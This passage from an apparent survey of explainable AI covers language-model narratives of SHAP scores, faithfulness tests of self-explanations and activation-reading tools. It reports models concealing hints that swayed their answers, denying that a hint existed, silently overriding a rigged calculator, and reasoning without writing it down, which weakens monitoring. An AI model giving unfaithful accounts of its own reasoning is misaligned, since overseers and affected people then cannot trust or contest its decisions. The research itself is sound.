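The measure for causes counts 19 words and phrases such as "due to" and "as a result", and adjusts for how quickly the text becomes predictable. It therefore detects causal wording without checking whether the text gives a real cause. The example narrative has only one such phrase, "as a result", which introduces the statement that the favourable factors outweigh the unfavourable one. That statement only puts the sum of the scores into words, and the narrative doesn't explain why being 22 should make someone a better risk.

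The narrative also describes the model as considering the size of the loan first and then the applicant's age. SHAP scores can't support this, because each score is an average over every possible order of the features.

### Wrong values, signs and ranks

To measure errors, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues have a second language model read each narrative and extract three things about every feature it mentions: its value, its sign (whether it raised or lowered the prediction), and its rank in importance. A program compares these with the original table:

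accuracy = correct items / items the narrative states

When the researchers scrambled the scores before generating 60 narratives, this method found errors in all 60. It wrongly flagged only one of 53 correct narratives written by people.

Van den Bulck and colleagues used the same measures in November 2026. Five language models each wrote 400 narratives about people whom a model had assessed unfavourably for credit, employment or education.

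| Language model | Value | Sign | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

With three features per narrative, at most about one in 24 of Claude's narratives had a wrong sign. The two small models got about a quarter of all signs wrong. Rank errors look more common partly because swapping two features counts as two errors.

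In 86% of the sign errors, the narrative presented a factor that counted in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. In the German credit data, for example, a "critical" credit history and having no checking account both helped applicants, according to SHAP. GPT-4o mini never described either effect correctly.

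Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had seen the same tendency when they reversed the signs and order of the scores in the prompt's table. A reversed table might imply that scoring five goals had hurt a football team's chance of an award. Depending on the language model, 15% to 31% of the signs in the narratives matched the original table instead of the reversed one. With ordinary tables, fewer than 4% of signs were wrong.

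This tendency could hide the faults that an explanation ought to reveal. Doctors noticed the fault in the pneumonia model because its curve for asthma contradicted what they knew. A language model that turned the asthma score into prose might "correct" it and report that asthma had raised the patient's risk.

### Causes that are true but not in the model

A program can check a narrative's values, signs and ranks against the table of attribution scores, but it can't check the causes the narrative gives, because the table doesn't list any. The statement that "a new job is easier to lose" may well be true, so a fact-checker would accept it, and it fits the sign of the score. But the loan model might have learned its weight for years in a job from something else, such as young applicants having both shorter careers and smaller incomes. The applicant could not tell this from the narrative.

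In the student data from Van den Bulck and colleagues, the model that predicted whether students would fail did not use their health, and the prompt stated this. GPT-4o mini nevertheless told some students that their very bad health could affect their ability to focus, which is plausible but had no bearing on the prediction. When the researchers changed healthier students' records to show bad health, the share of narratives that mentioned health rose from 2% to 44%.

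Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to detect bad causes with perplexity. "Exercise is unhealthy" has almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy". When they rewrote 47 causes from narratives to make them less reasonable, perplexity rose for 42. But it did not rise consistently for narratives based on reversed tables, perhaps because the language models gave plausible reasons for the wrong scores. The test can detect nonsensical causes, but language models rarely write them.

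### Checking and revising drafts

He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, correct narratives before anyone reads them. They divide the work among four agents, most of which are language models with different prompts:

- The Narrator writes and revises the text.
- The Faithful Evaluator extracts values, signs and ranks, and reports any that differ from the SHAP table.
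- The Faithful Critic looks up the correct entries and tells the Narrator what to change.
- The Coherence Agent suggests smoother wording.

The researchers started from the worst of four batches of drafts, in which 31 of 100 drafts contained at least one error. The best system used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and only the first two agents. By its own count, the number of drafts with errors fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and 3 after two. Less capable models needed more specific instructions. With Llama 3.3, the two-agent system left 23 faulty drafts, and adding the Critic reduced this to 13.

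The Coherence Agent made the results worse. When He and Martens added it and the Critic to the Claude system, 28 drafts still had errors after two revisions. Some of its suggestions grouped related features, which disrupted their order of importance. Others reversed a feature's effect to match common sense.

Some reported errors were misreadings by the Evaluator. For instance, it is hard to tell whether "slightly" or "marginally" describes the more important feature. Having five language models vote on each reading reduced the best system's final error count from 3 to 1.

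The researchers examined the drafts that the Evaluator rejected but did not systematically check those it passed, so these counts would not include errors it missed. No agent checks whether the stated causes are in the model, so the loan applicant's narrative would pass with its italicized text unchanged.

### Finding money mules at a bank

Banks have begun to use narratives. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, for finding money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. A model scores customers on 280 features, and three analysts investigate the customers with the highest scores.

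The first version gave analysts the score and a SHAP chart. They found the charts slow to interpret because they had to know what each feature meant, and names such as "txn_credit_p7d_p180d_ratio_sum" did not make this clear. The bank now sends the top ten features, with their meanings and typical values, to a language model, which returns a list of "red flags" in plain language, such as a sudden rise in incoming money compared with the account's usual level. Analysts reported that this took less effort and helped them decide quickly whether an alert was plausible.

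In the first month, analysts confirmed 89% of the alerts they reviewed, compared with 61% under the old fixed rules. Monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302. These figures don't show what the narratives contributed, because the bank replaced the rules with a trained model at the same time. The analysts also read the red flags before deciding whether to confirm an alert, and a list containing only grounds for suspicion could have influenced them.

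The bank had evaluators rate three language models on 20 alerts before choosing one. The winner, GPT-OSS-120B, averaged 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy, and the weakest averaged 2.55. Common errors included exaggerating SHAP scores, sometimes by a factor of ten. All 20 alerts concerned confirmed mules, so the test did not show how the narratives would describe an innocent customer.

The prompt forbids speculation, but one published narrative suggests that a customer might be trying to use established accounts for illicit purposes. Part of its evidence is that "the entity" has existed for over 32 years, but this may be the customer's age, which the bank records as days since birth.

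### Different narratives for different groups

Van den Bulck and colleagues also examined whether language models write different narratives for different social groups. The prediction models did not use protected attributes such as sex, age or race. The researchers gave these attributes to the language models in one condition, withheld them in another, and swapped them in a third, for example by relabelling a woman as a man. They found differences in accuracy, content and tone.

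The differences in accuracy came mostly from people's other features. In data on Saudi employees, having one to five years of experience counted in a person's favour, but GPT-4o mini reported the opposite in 37 of 39 cases. 53% of the women had this much experience, compared with 26% of the men, so GPT-4o mini gave the correct sign for the most important feature for only 37% of women but 70% of men. Young employees were at a similar disadvantage, and relabelling them as older made almost no difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 made too few errors to show any significant gap in accuracy.

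Even the more accurate models wrote different things about each group. For 38% of rejected non-white law school applicants and 12% of rejected white ones, Claude's narrative added that race and gender had played no role. Relabelling the non-white applicants as white reduced their figure to 10%. The disclaimers were true, but they left less room to explain anything else in narratives limited to 250 words. Narratives about non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of the features outside the top three when Claude was given their race, and 28.0% when it was not.

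GPT-4.1 used a less positive tone for boys than for girls in narratives about students. On a scale from −1 to 1 based on counts of positive and negative words, boys' narratives averaged 0.37 and girls' 0.44. Relabelling the girls as boys lowered their average to 0.36. The study did not test whether readers would notice such a gap.

Withholding the protected attributes removed most of the differences in content and tone but not those in accuracy. It also led GPT-4o mini to misstate whether employees had outside job offers in 20 of 38 cases, compared with 6 when it had the attributes. Only Claude and GPT-4.1 with the attributes withheld showed no significant differences between groups. Both are commercial services, so a lender that used them would have to send its applicants' details to another company.

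## Testing whether the words match the model

A program can check a narrative about the loan model against the SHAP scores that went into the prompt. If a bank instead gives the application to a language model and asks for a decision and the reasons, there are no scores to check against. Researchers usually test such explanations by changing the model's input and seeing whether its answer changes.

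### Why a fluent explanation can be false

A language model produces text one word at a time, picking words that are likely to follow the text so far. Suppose it is given a loan application and outputs "refuse". If someone asks why, it continues a text that contains the application, the refusal and the question. It is likely to mention credit inquiries, because people often mention them when writing about refused loans. It could be just as likely to mention them if the refusal had actually depended on the applicant's postcode.

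Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning can influence the answer, but the answer also depends directly on everything in the application. For example, a model can write only about the applicant's income and then refuse the application because of the postcode.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that readers mistake text trained to accompany a process for a report on that process. They compare this with findings in psychology that people's accounts of their own behaviour can differ from what governed it.

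### Changing the input that the text calls decisive

Ding and colleagues tested explanations of images by altering the feature that an explanation cited. The same test works on written cases. If a model's explanation for refusing a loan is five recent credit inquiries, a tester can change the five to one, leave everything else the same, and ask again. Asking several times helps, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. If the model still refuses every time, the inquiries were not decisive.

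The inquiries may still have had some influence. In the linear loan model, inquiries had the highest SHAP score, yet the model would have predicted default even without them. The test refutes only the claim that fewer inquiries would have led to approval, but most applicants would take "because of your inquiries" to mean that.

A tester can also start from a change that reverses the model's answer and check whether the explanation mentions it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two patients whose records differ only in age. If a model diagnoses heart disease in only one of them, age made the difference, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

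Both versions of the test require sensible changes to the input. As Mayne and colleagues point out, earlier researchers often inserted random words, which can produce text that nobody would write. Others changed one fact at a time, which misses effects that depend on a combination of facts. When Mayne and colleagues applied one earlier method to breast cancer records, it produced patients with medically inconsistent details. A model's answer about an impossible patient is weak evidence of how it answers about real ones.

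### Planting an influence

Another test adds something known to sway the answer and checks whether the explanation mentions it. A tester might add the sentence "I think this one should be approved" to the loan application. If adding the sentence changes the model's decision from refusal to approval, an explanation that mentions only the applicant's savings has left out what changed the answer.

Miles Turpin and colleagues used this test in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. As *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts, text suggesting a particular answer shifted the models' answers significantly, but their written reasoning did not mention it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues measured how often reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought, acknowledge hints they have used, and found that the models often did not. Follow-up work documented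 models writing that a question contained no hint when the hint had demonstrably affected their answer.

More recent models may acknowledge a hint in their reasoning but leave it out of the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) gives three extreme cases:

| Model | Reasoning that acknowledged the hint | Answers that acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
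| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

Someone who read only the final answers would hardly ever learn of the hint. These figures are approximate because they come from a keyword search, but the gaps are too large for the imprecision to matter much.

Smaller differences are harder to trust because the result depends on the method used to decide what counts as an acknowledgement. In the same study, a Claude Sonnet model classified 69.7% of the explanations as faithful overall, while a combination of keyword rules and another language model classified 82.6% as faithful. For hints that invited the tested model to agree with a user, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points.

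Researchers also disagree about whether leaving out a hint makes an explanation unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An explanation always leaves out some causes, and Miller found that people normally give only one or two. For instance, the sentence in favour of approval might have led the model to give more weight to the applicant's savings. An explanation that cites the savings would then be incomplete but not false. However, a reader deciding whether to trust the approval would surely want to know about the sentence.

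The test also stops working if models no longer follow the hints, because the explanation then has no influence to acknowledge. Mayne and colleagues report that this is happening as models improve. They quote Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which said the company lacked "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

### Predicting the model's next answer

Mayne and colleagues propose a test that works whether or not a model makes mistakes. If an explanation correctly reports what the model bases its decisions on, a reader should be able to use it to predict the model's answer to a similar case. This property is called simulatability.

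Suppose a language model predicts that a 45-year-old man with chest pain does not have heart disease, and explains that his normal blood pressure and cholesterol outweigh the pain. The reader then gets the record of a similar man with high cholesterol and has to predict the model's answer. The explanation suggests that the answer may change. Each reader makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it, and the score is

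gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 75% to 80%, it adds 5 of the 25 percentage points still available, a gain of 20%. A negative gain means the explanation misled its readers.

The researchers used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, on subjects including diabetes, income and moral dilemmas. Most pairs were real records that differed in one or two features, which avoids unrealistic cases. The readers were five language models. Explanations from all 18 models tested raised the readers' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 36.5% of the possible improvement. The average gain ranged from 6.0% for moral dilemmas to 42.8% for diabetes.

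Even a perfect explanation would not score 100%, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, the researchers calculated that a reader who always guessed the model's most common answer would score 77.8%. Its explanations scored 35.6%, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

An explanation might help simply because it contains sensible reasons, whatever the model did. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer.

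| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations did better in every family, even when the other model was more capable. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some access to their own decision-making that an outsider lacks. But the other models' explanations achieved about nine-tenths of the gain, even though those models had no access to the original model's workings. Most of the benefit seems to come from reasons that any good model would give for the same answer. These reasons help with prediction because the models tend to decide in similar ways.

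The test also identifies explanations that mislead. Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations left all five readers with the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and cited a principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. A reader who saw only this answer would have had no reason to doubt the principle, but when the researchers swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

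Misleading explanations did not usually conceal a social bias. In predictions of income, they were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. In predictions of whether breast cancer would return, they were 1.83 times as common when only one of the two patients had received radiotherapy. The models may simply have been bad at describing how they used these facts.

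In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) also tested human readers. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question, such as "Do all birds fly?", and predicted its answer to a variant, such as "Do some birds fly?". They predicted more accurately when they also saw its explanation, whether GPT-4 had written its reasoning before answering or justified the answer afterwards.

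When language models took the readers' place, the explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and about 15 for a stronger one, which could already predict many answers without help. The size of the improvement therefore depends on the reader as well as the explanation. Part of the improvement may also come from readers guessing more often. Without explanations, the weaker model's accuracy on one kind of variant was only 40.5%, worse than a coin toss, apparently because declining to guess counted as a failure.

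A high score shows that an explanation predicts the model's decisions well on similar cases, but not that it describes how the model computes them. A rule such as "it refuses people with many inquiries" could predict most decisions of a model that instead uses something closely correlated with inquiries. The rule would fail for applicants in whom the two differ.

### Putting a network's internal activity into words

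Some researchers try to derive explanations from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, instead of asking the model for its reasons. One approach labels the network's units one at a time. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated this in 2023 for GPT-2, an early language model. Their program collected the passages that activated a unit most strongly and had a language model label what they had in common. It then scored each label by how well the label predicted the unit's activity on other text.

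Suppose the passages that most strongly activate a unit are all about late loan repayments, so its label is "missed payments". A second language model reads only the label and predicts high activity for "he missed two instalments" and low activity for "he bought a car". If the unit's measured activity matches these predictions, the label gets a high score. But the unit might respond to the word "missed". The label would then wrongly predict low activity for "she missed the bus", and a test using only financial text would not reveal the error. As Šekrst and Geld note, Bills and colleagues acknowledged that the score cannot separate what a unit responds to from something correlated with it.

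Labels can still help with detection. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose units partly by their automated descriptions and the passages that activated them most strongly. These units generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

A newer approach reads many units at once. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer plain-language questions about them, such as whether they represent the loan applicant's postcode. But *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that the answers don't show how confident the oracle is, and that oracles often answer even when their confidence is low. The question can also suggest an answer, so an oracle asked about postcodes could give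 a plausible reply without using the activations.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the question. Their method, which they developed at Anthropic, uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy turns an activation into a short text. The second sees only that text and tries to recreate the activation. Training rewards the pair for making the recreated numbers as close as possible to the originals. The researchers report the result as

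share recovered = 1 − (average squared error / average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

This objective does not require the text to be readable, so the researchers first train both copies on ordinary summaries of the passages being processed. They also penalise the first copy for departing too far from that style. The share recovered is typically 0.3 to 0.4 after this preparation, and further training on three Claude models raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

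The texts have helped researchers find the causes of strange behaviour. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The translated activations referred to the user as Russian well before the reply began, even before the message mentioned vodka. The researchers therefore suspected that someone had translated the prompts of some training examples into English but not the responses, and they found such examples.

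In another case, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The translations indicated that it had worked out the answer beforehand and used that instead of the calculator's result. A separate method that traces the influence of internal features supported this account.

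Editing the text and converting it back into numbers can change what the model does. Claude Opus 4.6 normally completed one rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words to fit "mouse" throughout the translation, then added the resulting difference to the model's activations. The line stopped ending in "rabbit" about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. This is better evidence than fluency because it tests the text's content against the model's behaviour.

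But the texts contain many false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a translation could name a historical source that the passage never mentioned, and that training did not reduce the rate of such errors. Statements about a passage's general theme were more reliable than specific details, as were statements that recurred over several words. These findings cover only statements about the passage, which the researchers could check by reading it. They had no comparable way to check statements about the model's reasoning.

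Šekrst and Geld object to the training objective. Recreating an activation from a text shows that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, but not that it describes the activation correctly. Similarly, a courier told to deliver a parcel to the bakery on the corner will find the right building even if the bakery closed years ago. Šekrst and Geld accept that editing experiments show an activation influences the output, but not that the activation is a "belief", as some descriptions of the method call it. They also worry that regulators who hear that the method reveals a model's thoughts will treat the absence of a suspicious translation as proof that nothing is wrong.

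The planted-influence test shows how much this matters for explaining single answers. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, a small model, 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square next to each correct option, then one with the square next to a wrong option. When the model answered the last question wrongly, they removed the square and asked again to find out whether the square had caused the error. A language model then had to judge whether it had, based on the activation at the square, translated into words.

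Bazzani and Mossing improved the method by using activations from more layers and positions, and by rewarding true statements and penalising false ones near the end of training. False statements became much less common. When they applied these rewards throughout training, the texts became vague. Most of their test results improved, but the method got no better at telling whether the square had caused the error, and this ability did not improve after the first 100 of 500 training rounds. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have answered in other circumstances.

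*Would this change your answer?* (2026) supports this suggestion. It tested how well predictors could tell whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Predictors that could use tools for reading activations did no better than one that saw only the written conversation. The translations usually mentioned both the thing edited and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. An applicant who asks why the model refused her wants to know that cause.

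The tools are more useful for finding out what a model represents but does not report. Bazzani and Mossing found that Qwen3-8B could identify an essay writer's native language better from translations of its own activations than from the essay. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team sees growing urgency in improving, evaluating and deploying tools that inspect activations directly, because it is concerned that more capable models will do more of their thinking without writing it down. People who read only a model's outputs and written reasoning would then catch fewer problems. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If the trend continues, tests of the written reasoning will cover less and less of what determines the answer.

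### Does a justification have to be faithful?

Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the judge is the best argument that an unfaithful justification is worse than none. The judge might have questioned the forecast if no explanation had come with it.

The opposing view is that a justification is good if its statements are true and support the conclusion. This view draws on how people treat each other's reasons. Many of the physicians Clancey described gave reasons for their prescriptions that they had evidently not used in making them, and this did not make the prescriptions worse. A court reviewing a judgment examines the written reasons and does not try to reconstruct the judge's thinking.

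This view fails for debugging. A developer who wants to know why a pneumonia model rates asthmatics as low-risk learns nothing from a true statement about the patient's youth. But the explanation doesn't have to be right in every detail. Anthropic's researchers found the faulty training examples with the help of translations that often get details wrong, but they used the translations only to suggest where to look.

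Someone contesting a decision needs to know whether the explanation is faithful and whether the reasons are good. A bank might cite five credit inquiries when its refusal actually depended on the applicant's postcode. Proving that four of the inquiries were errors would then achieve nothing. If the bank faithfully reports that it used her postcode, she has a strong case, because that is a bad reason. The Court of Justice's phrase "actually applied" also suggests that explanations should be faithful.

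The comparison with people is also incomplete, because people can hold each other to the reasons they give. An official who refuses one application on principle has to explain herself if she grants the next one against the same principle. GPT-5.2's first answer cited a principle about not taking active measures, but its answer no longer followed that principle when the men and women were swapped, and nobody would have noticed without the second question. A bank could take on this obligation by promising to reconsider every refusal whose stated reason turns out to be wrong. The stated reason would then matter to the applicant even if it had not determined the model's answer, because showing that it was wrong would oblige the bank to reconsider.

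Good reasons can be enough for someone deciding whether to act on a program's advice, if she can check them. A doctor who reads that a patient's potassium is low, and that low potassium makes digitalis more dangerous, can confirm both facts and reduce the dose. How the program arrived at the suggestion makes no difference to the patient.

But the reasons are only weak evidence until the doctor checks them, because a language model can write a convincing case for a wrong answer as well as for a right one. If it did so equally often for both, a convincing case would be no evidence that the answer was right. When the doctor can't check the reasons, she is relying on the model's past accuracy and needs a faithful account of what its predictions depend on. Without one, she may trust it for the wrong patient, as with the pneumonia model and asthmatics.

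## What readers do with a plain-language explanation

Readers can check many of the reasons a program gives, but only experiments can show whether they do and whether checking improves their decisions. Researchers have measured four outcomes, and a good result on one does not guarantee good results on the others.

A loan officer who reads a narrative about the applicant with five credit inquiries may like it because it is clear. She may understand the model well enough to work out what it would predict for someone with one inquiry, and she may follow the advice and refuse the loan. Whether her decision is correct depends on whether the applicant would have repaid. A well-written narrative about a wrong prediction could have all three effects and still lead her to the wrong decision.

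### Liking and understanding

Responses to XAIstories and to Qian Yang's prototype suggest that most readers like explanations in words. But in the stock experiment, even the most satisfied group did worse than a coin toss.

Readers may like an explanation because it agrees with them. Many of the clinicians interviewed by Haas and colleagues felt that the SHAP chart matched their experience, and one said they would have guessed the same top-ranked blood marker. Preferences also vary between groups. According to a news report, *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations in terms of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were more satisfied with counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the result.

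Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, tested the content of an explanation separately from its format (chart or text). They showed participants fictional patients with possible cancer of the stomach or gullet, each with a risk estimate from a calculator called QCancer. Some explanations were SHAP charts. Others used a simpler method, Occlusion-1, which resets one feature at a time to a healthy person's value and reports how much the predicted risk changes. The researchers presented the Occlusion-1 results as either a chart or a list of short statements, such as "heavy smoking increased this risk by 17.675% (relative to non-smoker)".

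The table shows how well people thought they understood each explanation, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | SHAP chart | Occlusion-1 chart | Occlusion-1 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public (94 people) | 5.62 | 5.49 | 6.55 |
| Medical students (69 people) | 6.18 | 6.81 | 6.73 |

Putting the same numbers into words raised the public's rating by about a point, but the medical students rated the two Occlusion-1 formats about equally.

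The researchers then asked what the percentages in the explanation meant and offered four definitions, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The published odds imply that a typical participant chose correctly between 24% and 39% of the time, depending on the group and method. Only the medical students who had seen Occlusion-1 did reliably better than guessing, although a description of the percentages had accompanied every explanation on the previous page. Most participants could name the feature with the largest percentage, so they could read the ranking without knowing what the numbers measured. Rago and colleagues combined the chart and text versions in this test, so the results don't show whether text helps people understand.

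The numbers are confusing even in plain sentences. One patient's predicted risk was 31.9%, but the five increases listed for her add up to 110.6 percentage points. Each figure is correct, but they add up to more than the total because the risk factors reinforce one another, so removing any one of them removes much of the same risk. A reader who took each figure as a share of the total would badly misunderstand them.

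### Weight of advice

To measure how far people follow a program, researchers often ask them to decide, show them the advice, and let them decide again. They then calculate

weight of advice = (final decision − first decision) / (advice − first decision)

Suppose a surgeon plans to order two units of blood for an operation and a program recommends six. If she changes her order to five, the weight of advice is (5 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 0.75. It would be 0 if she stayed at two and 1 if she ordered six. A negative value means someone moved away from the advice, and a value above 1 means they went past it. If she had planned to order six from the start, the measure would be undefined.

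Very different behaviour can produce the same average. A group averages 0.5 if everyone moves halfway towards the advice, or if half the group adopts it completely and the other half ignores it.

The measure also doesn't depend on whether the advice was right. The surgeon's change reduced her error from four units to one if the patient needed six units, but increased it from one unit to two if the patient needed three. The weight of advice is 0.75 in both cases.

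### Decisions about blood products

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025), published in *npj Digital Medicine*, reports a trial with 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. They read descriptions of patients and made decisions before and after seeing a program's advice. Each participant saw six cases in each of three advice formats: the result alone, the result with SHAP scores, and the result with SHAP scores and a clinical explanation. The researchers balanced the order of the formats so that practice would not favour one of them.

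Across all participants, the weight of advice averaged about 0.50 with the result alone, 0.61 with SHAP added, and 0.74 with both SHAP and the clinical explanation. The table gives the averages for each group. The group sizes are calculated from the trial's published averages.

| Group | People | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical explanation | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 43 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.004 |
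| Fellows | 9 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.135 |
| Faculty | 11 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.001 |
| Medical departments | 24 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.001 |
| Surgical departments | 20 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.670 |
| Emergency departments | 14 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.001 |
| Other departments | 5 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.368 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the format had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

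Among staff of surgical departments, the average satisfaction score rose from 18.0 with the result alone to 31.0 with the clinical explanation, and the average trust score rose from 25.1 to 30.9. Both changes were significant, but the change in how far staff followed the advice was not. The trial had only 20 people, whose responses varied widely, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect on how far they followed the advice.

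The clinical explanation affected senior doctors the most. Faculty gave the result alone much less weight than residents did, but with the clinical explanation both groups gave it the same weight on average. This was an improvement if the faculty had been ignoring good advice, but it removed a useful caution if the advice was sometimes wrong. The trial's measures of acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability cannot show which was the case, because none of them depends on what the patients needed.

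The clinical explanation always came with SHAP scores, and no format included text that gave no real reason. Participants may have responded to the medical content or just to the greater amount of material.

### Explanations made of pictures

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) measured both reliance and accuracy, with explanations that used pictures instead of text. Nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician estimated how many days into a pregnancy each of 65 ultrasound images had been taken. They worked first without help, then with a model's estimates, and then with explanations as well. The explanations showed parts of the scan next to similar parts of scans from the model's training data.

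| | No help | Model's estimate | Estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The estimates clearly helped, but adding explanations made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance. It did make people slightly more confident. Everyone saw the explanations last, so practice could account for some of the small improvement.

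Individual results varied widely around the averages. With explanations, one participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, and another's fell from 97% to 69%. Participants who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would improve.

Nicolson and colleagues define over-reliance as relying on the model when the person's own estimate was better, and under-reliance as ignoring the model when its estimate was better. When participants saw explanations, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance. The model's average error on its own was only 9.4 days, so the participants would have done better by copying it. However, they had no training in estimating age by eye, and a person who usually estimates better than the model should rely on it less.

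### Following wrong predictions

For a choice between two answers, accuracy depends on how often people follow correct predictions and how often they follow wrong ones:

accuracy = p × F + (1 − p) × (1 − G)

Here p is the share of predictions that are correct, F is how often people follow correct predictions, and G, which measures over-reliance, is how often they follow wrong ones.

When a model is usually right, an explanation can improve people's decisions just by persuading them to follow the model more often. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and people follow 80% of its correct predictions and 50% of its wrong ones. Their decisions are then right 71% of the time. If an explanation raises both rates of following by ten points, their decisions are right 75% of the time, even though they are no better at telling correct predictions from wrong ones.

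Marusich and colleagues tested persuasion directly with 320 participants recruited online, who judged either whether someone earned above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. GPT-4o made a prediction from each person's record. One group saw only the prediction, and the others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive narrative. GPT-4o was explaining its own predictions, so there were no attribution scores to check the narratives against. Each participant judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether the answer was right.

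Accuracy did not change significantly as the narratives became more persuasive (p = 0.44), although the researchers had expected it to fall. The type of explanation affected how often people followed GPT-4o (p = 0.03). Neutral narratives increased this most clearly, and extremely persuasive ones had less effect, perhaps because readers found them unconvincing. In an exploratory analysis, people followed wrong predictions more often when they saw a narrative, and this increase was at least as large as the increase for correct predictions.

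These results are compatible with a small effect on accuracy. If people followed both correct and incorrect predictions five points more often, and GPT-4o was right 70% of the time, the formula gives a gain of two points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. There was no sign of a larger benefit from the persuasive narratives. About 30% of people who saw the prediction alone or a neutral narrative were more accurate than GPT-4o, compared with about 23% of those who saw a persuasive one, though this difference was not significant. People also took longest to answer after reading the extremely persuasive narratives.

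Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found larger effects in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles in 12 photographs. A classifier gave each person ten correct predictions and two wrong ones. Some participants saw only the prediction and the classifier's confidence. Others also saw a heatmap of the important areas, similar photographs, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can read images. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with no help.

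| Participants saw | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Each format that helped more when the classifier was right also did more harm when it was wrong. Text had the best overall result because the classifier was right five times out of six. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate classifier, text would lose its advantage over the prediction alone once accuracy fell below about 58%. Even with this classifier, the overall advantage was only about three points, and the uncertainty ranges of the two figures overlap.

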